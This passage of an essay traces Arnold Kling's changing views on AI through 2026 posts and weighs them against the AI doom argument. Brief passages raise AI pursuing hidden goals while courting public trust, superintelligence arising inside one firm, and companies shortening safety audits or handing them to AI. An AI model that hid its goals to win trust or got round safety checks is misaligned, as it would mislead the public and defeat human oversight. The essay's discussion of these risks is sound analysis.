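A skeptic can answer that the same arithmetic would make people fear every prediction of catastrophe. If ten unrelated predictions each deserved a 10 percent chance, about one should come true. The economists of the 1970s had good reason to give the resource models less weight than that, because they could name what the models left out. But their doubt then rested on a specific fault in the models, not on uncertainty alone. A skeptic about AI likewise needs to identify a specific fault in the doom argument, such as its neglect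 of how people would respond to danger.

Kling concluded in 2000 that Kurzweil's forecast was unreliable, not that the future would be safe, so Alexander's reply does not refute him. In *Beyond Language Models*, Kling bases his doubt on the complexity of the physical and social worlds, which is a claim about AI's limits and not an appeal to ignorance. The reply does apply to anyone who treats the failures of past forecasters as evidence that AI will do no great harm.

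In 2009, Kling wanted a "robust" position. The experts he distrusted then were saying that AI could work, and he lost little by doubting them as long as they failed. But a position that is robust to error must also hold up if AI works better than expected and turns out to be dangerous. Tighter security at AI companies would meet that standard, because it would sacrifice fairly little if the doom argument is wrong and could matter enormously if it is right. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would not, since people would give up whatever cures and wealth AI might have brought if the danger was never real. Someone as sure as Yudkowsky would accept that loss, but someone who distrusts confident forecasts has reason to start with measures that sacrifice less.

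## How has Kling's view changed since ChatGPT appeared?

Kling once doubted that AI would work, and now he uses it. He came to think AI more capable, but that doesn't show whether he also came to think it more dangerous, which he discusses much less in his posts.

### From 2009 to 2025

By 2024, when he wrote about central planning for Reason, Kling had a higher opinion of AI's abilities than in 2009, though he did not grant that it understood anything. The article addressed people who expected too much good from AI, not people who feared it.

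AI became a regular subject of Kling's newsletter, *In My Tribe*. On 23 September 2025, Kling (2025) announced an essay in the policy quarterly *National Affairs* under the title "Perspective on AI." The same week, he linked to the economist J. Zachary Mazlish on AI and to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about how to use it.

By 2026 he was also publishing posts called "AI Links," which collect passages by other writers. He comments on some passages but not others, so including one shows only that he thought it worth reading.

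### June 2026: no killer app

Scott Alexander had argued that AI is spreading faster than the personal computer did. He estimated that computers took about twenty years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and that early AI has beaten that pace in nearly every way. Kling (2026) quoted this in *AI links, 6/21/2026* and disagreed. He did not think language models had a "killer app," a use so valuable that people adopt the technology just for that. Personal computers had two, word processing and spreadsheets.

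He also saw that "power users" of AI could do things with it that he could not. He named Mollick and the software engineers who work with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision. He did not see these users' skills "diffusing any time soon."

This doubt is very different from the one he had in 2009, when he thought the machines would fall short. He now thinks they can already do more than most people, himself included, know how to ask of them.

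But the skills may matter less as AI improves, and Kling partly concedes this in the same post. He has long complained about software that makes people hunt through menus, such as the courseware at the University of Austin, and he wants to ask for things in plain English instead. Alexander had argued that AI could install itself in a company. Kling took this to mean that AI will soon be able to tell managers, "Sit back. I'll kill the menu interface for you." If so, ordinary users won't need to become power users. Kling introduced Alexander's point with "On the other hand" and did not say which consideration he thought mattered more.

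He ended with a case that suggests AI will spread slowly, commenting, "Diffusion is very hard!" Phil Le-Brun and Jana Werner describe a financial services team that used AI to modernize 100,000 lines of old code in a weekend, saving three months of manual work. The company's security board then insisted on a line-by-line check of the new code and scheduled four months for it. If the manual work would have taken three calendar months, AI made the coding about 45 times faster but shortened the whole project only from seven months to a little over four.

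The example is useful for forecasting economic growth, but it is less reassuring about safety, because the slow step was the safety check. A company that resents waiting four months for permission has a reason to shorten the audit or hand it to another AI, and the more capable AI becomes, the more the company loses with each month of checking. The board in this story insisted on the check, but a competitor's board might not.

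### Could an AI write his newsletter?

In the June post, Kling also asked why an AI couldn't take over Alexander's newsletter, or his own. He suggested that AI might lack some important skill and be far from acquiring it, or that perhaps nobody had asked it to try, but he left the question open. A reader suggested that an AI might lack only an interesting personality, and was not sure it lacked that.

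Kling's question resembles his baseball test of 2008, but this time he did not assume that the machine would fail. The new test is also much easier to run. Someone could give an AI his archive, have it write a month of posts, and see whether subscribers could tell them from his own. Kling has been publishing his opinions for more than twenty years, so the archive reflects a good deal of whatever tacit knowledge goes into a post. Passing the test would still not show that an AI could have become Kling without that archive, or that it would have anything new to contribute the following year.

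In the meantime he recommends treating AI as a partner in a group project, which students can gain from only if they contribute. He was commenting on the writer Steven Johnson, who distinguishes harmful "cognitive offloading," such as having a chatbot research and write a student's paper, from harmless kinds, such as using a search program instead of the library's card index. Johnson also shows his drafts to an AI and asks it what he has missed.

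The one warning about AI in the June post comes from Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech campaigner. He fears that AI could enforce an elite's consensus without banning any books, by making some questions harder to ask and some conclusions harder to imagine. He adds that AI could also expose errors and hold institutions to higher standards. Kling responded only to this more hopeful point, agreeing that AI could show how badly universities are behaving but saying that nobody needs AI to see that.

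Lukianoff's fear is about people using AI to control other people's thinking, so someone could share it and still reject the doom argument.

### July 2026: Narayanan on gradual change

A month later, Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026) opened with Yascha Mounk's interview of Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. Narayanan expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the work that lacks a specification, including deciding what to do next. He says they won't hand this work over because nobody can be sure that an AI will do "a halfway reasonable job" on something unlike anything done before.

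Narayanan also explains why executives expect change sooner than it will come. A chief executive uses an AI to build, in twenty minutes, a prototype that would have taken two people two weeks. The executive doesn't see the remaining 90 or even 99 percent of the work, which turns a prototype into a product that other people can use and maintain. The employees who do that work know about it, but much of what they know never reaches the executive. Kling doesn't comment on this, but the executive's position resembles that of the planner in Hayek's argument.

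Kling then discusses a coding tournament in Tokyo, which OpenAI won. OpenAI had separate agents working on all the problems at once, while a human competitor can solve only one at a time. Kai Williams, whose report Kling quotes, relays the argument that the AI solved the first four problems fast enough to have won without this advantage. But Williams adds that a tournament tests only the writing of the program, which is the middle of what Narayanan and a co-author call a sandwich. Somebody must find out what users need beforehand and get the program into use afterwards. AI agents could not yet organize a focus group or negotiate with colleagues over a new release.

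This fits Kling's distinction between the digital and social realms well. The AI beat everyone at the digital part of the job, and the parts still left to people involved dealing with other people. But Williams qualifies this with "yet," and a machine that can hold a conversation seems capable of handling a focus group or a negotiation.

Narayanan also makes an economic argument. He says about 95 percent of jobs in rich countries already serve no basic need, and he expects that share to approach 100 percent. He thinks AI will do most of the work but won't create most of the value, because anyone can reproduce what an AI does and competition will push the price down. Value will instead move to whatever is still scarce. One of Kling's readers was unconvinced, having found that AI tailors its answers to each person's questions.

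Even if Narayanan is right about prices, a low price doesn't mean that whoever controls a product has little power. Tap water is cheap, but whoever controls a city's supply could do the city great harm. If AI did nearly all the necessary work, people might earn good wages for the rest and still depend on machines for food and electricity.

### Where gradual change might end

In a July lecture at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the view that AI is a "normal technology," one whose effects arrive gradually as people adapt to it. He said this holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, though he does not think any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

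The exception covers much of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A superintelligence might arise inside one company before most businesses had learned to use its predecessors. A bank's delay in approving the latest coding tool would not hinder an AI like Sable. Slow adoption does still help, because it gives people more time to find faults in weaker systems and leaves fewer factories and power stations under AI control when a stronger system arrives.

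Kling's July post is almost all quotation, so it can't establish that he accepts Narayanan's view, with or without the exception. The post also quotes the media theorist Andrey Mir, who writes that by the time people could routinely mine asteroids, they would also be able to leave biology behind and live in digital form. Kling had rejected brain emulation in 2008 because he thought a mind depends on its body, and quoting Mir without objection is poor evidence that he has changed his view.

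Kling also quotes the literary scholar Hollis Robbins without comment. She thinks verbal ability was prized for two thousand years because it was scarce, and that AI has ended that scarcity. She is "bearish on the knowledge economy."

### Autumn 2026: larger hopes

In October Kling argued that investors may miss a large part of AI's economic effect when they estimate it from a total addressable market, as they often do. This is the revenue a product could earn if it won every possible customer. EconoTimes' *Arnold Kling Questions TAM Calculations for AI's Economic Effects* (2026) reports that he thought estimates based on today's industries could leave out industries that AI makes possible. He pointed to how much American homes changed over the twentieth century. Similarly, someone in 1900 who estimated the value of electricity from household spending on candles and gas lamps would have missed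 the refrigerator and the television.

He offered no figure of his own for AI's effect on national income, which is consistent with his long distrust of precise forecasts. His October argument does not contradict his complaint in June that AI has no killer app, since electricity took decades to reach most homes and then changed nearly everything in them. But he seems more open to a large effect than he was in 2009, when he expected computers and robots to matter without changing everything.

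On 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Kling Says Trust in AI Could Help End the Post-Truth Era* (2026), Kling argued that if the public came to trust AI, society might move beyond a time when people choose media that match their politics and have lost faith in institutions. But he thought that people who believe the models lean left may refuse to accept their answers.

This change is bigger than it may appear because Kling ranks the social realm as the hardest of his three. If AI became a source that both political sides trusted, it would succeed at a social task at which newspapers and universities have failed.

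It would also have great influence. The value of public trust depends on whether the AI deserves it, and an AI with hidden goals would have as much reason to seek trust as an honest one. Political bias is easier to notice because the side it hurts will complain. Nobody has the same incentive to look for a bias that favors the AI itself. Anyone who shares Kling's hope therefore has a reason to care about Yudkowsky and Soares's question of whether engineers can know what a model is really pursuing.

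### Which doubts remain

Kling no longer doubts that AI will be of much use. In *Beyond Language Models*, he says he is grateful for the tools and credits the companies with having "achieved a great deal." He still believes that the physical and social worlds are much harder for a machine, and he still doubts that genuine AI is near. His old claim was that engineers were going about AI the wrong way, and he now adds that people and organizations will be slow to learn to use what the engineers have built.

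It is harder to say whether he has become more worried. The June and July posts don't mention human extinction, a pause in AI development or Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Alexander takes the chance of doom seriously, but the passages Kling quotes from him are about how quickly businesses will adopt AI. Kling may think an AI takeover too unlikely to discuss, or he may find adoption more interesting.

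He also doesn't explain in them, or in *Beyond Language Models*, why his estimate of AI's abilities rose. The obvious explanation is that he tried the products and they worked. He doesn't revisit the claim that AI researchers were repeating the central planners' mistake, so readers can't tell whether he thinks he was wrong about how machines could acquire tacit knowledge or thinks language models have succeeded without it.
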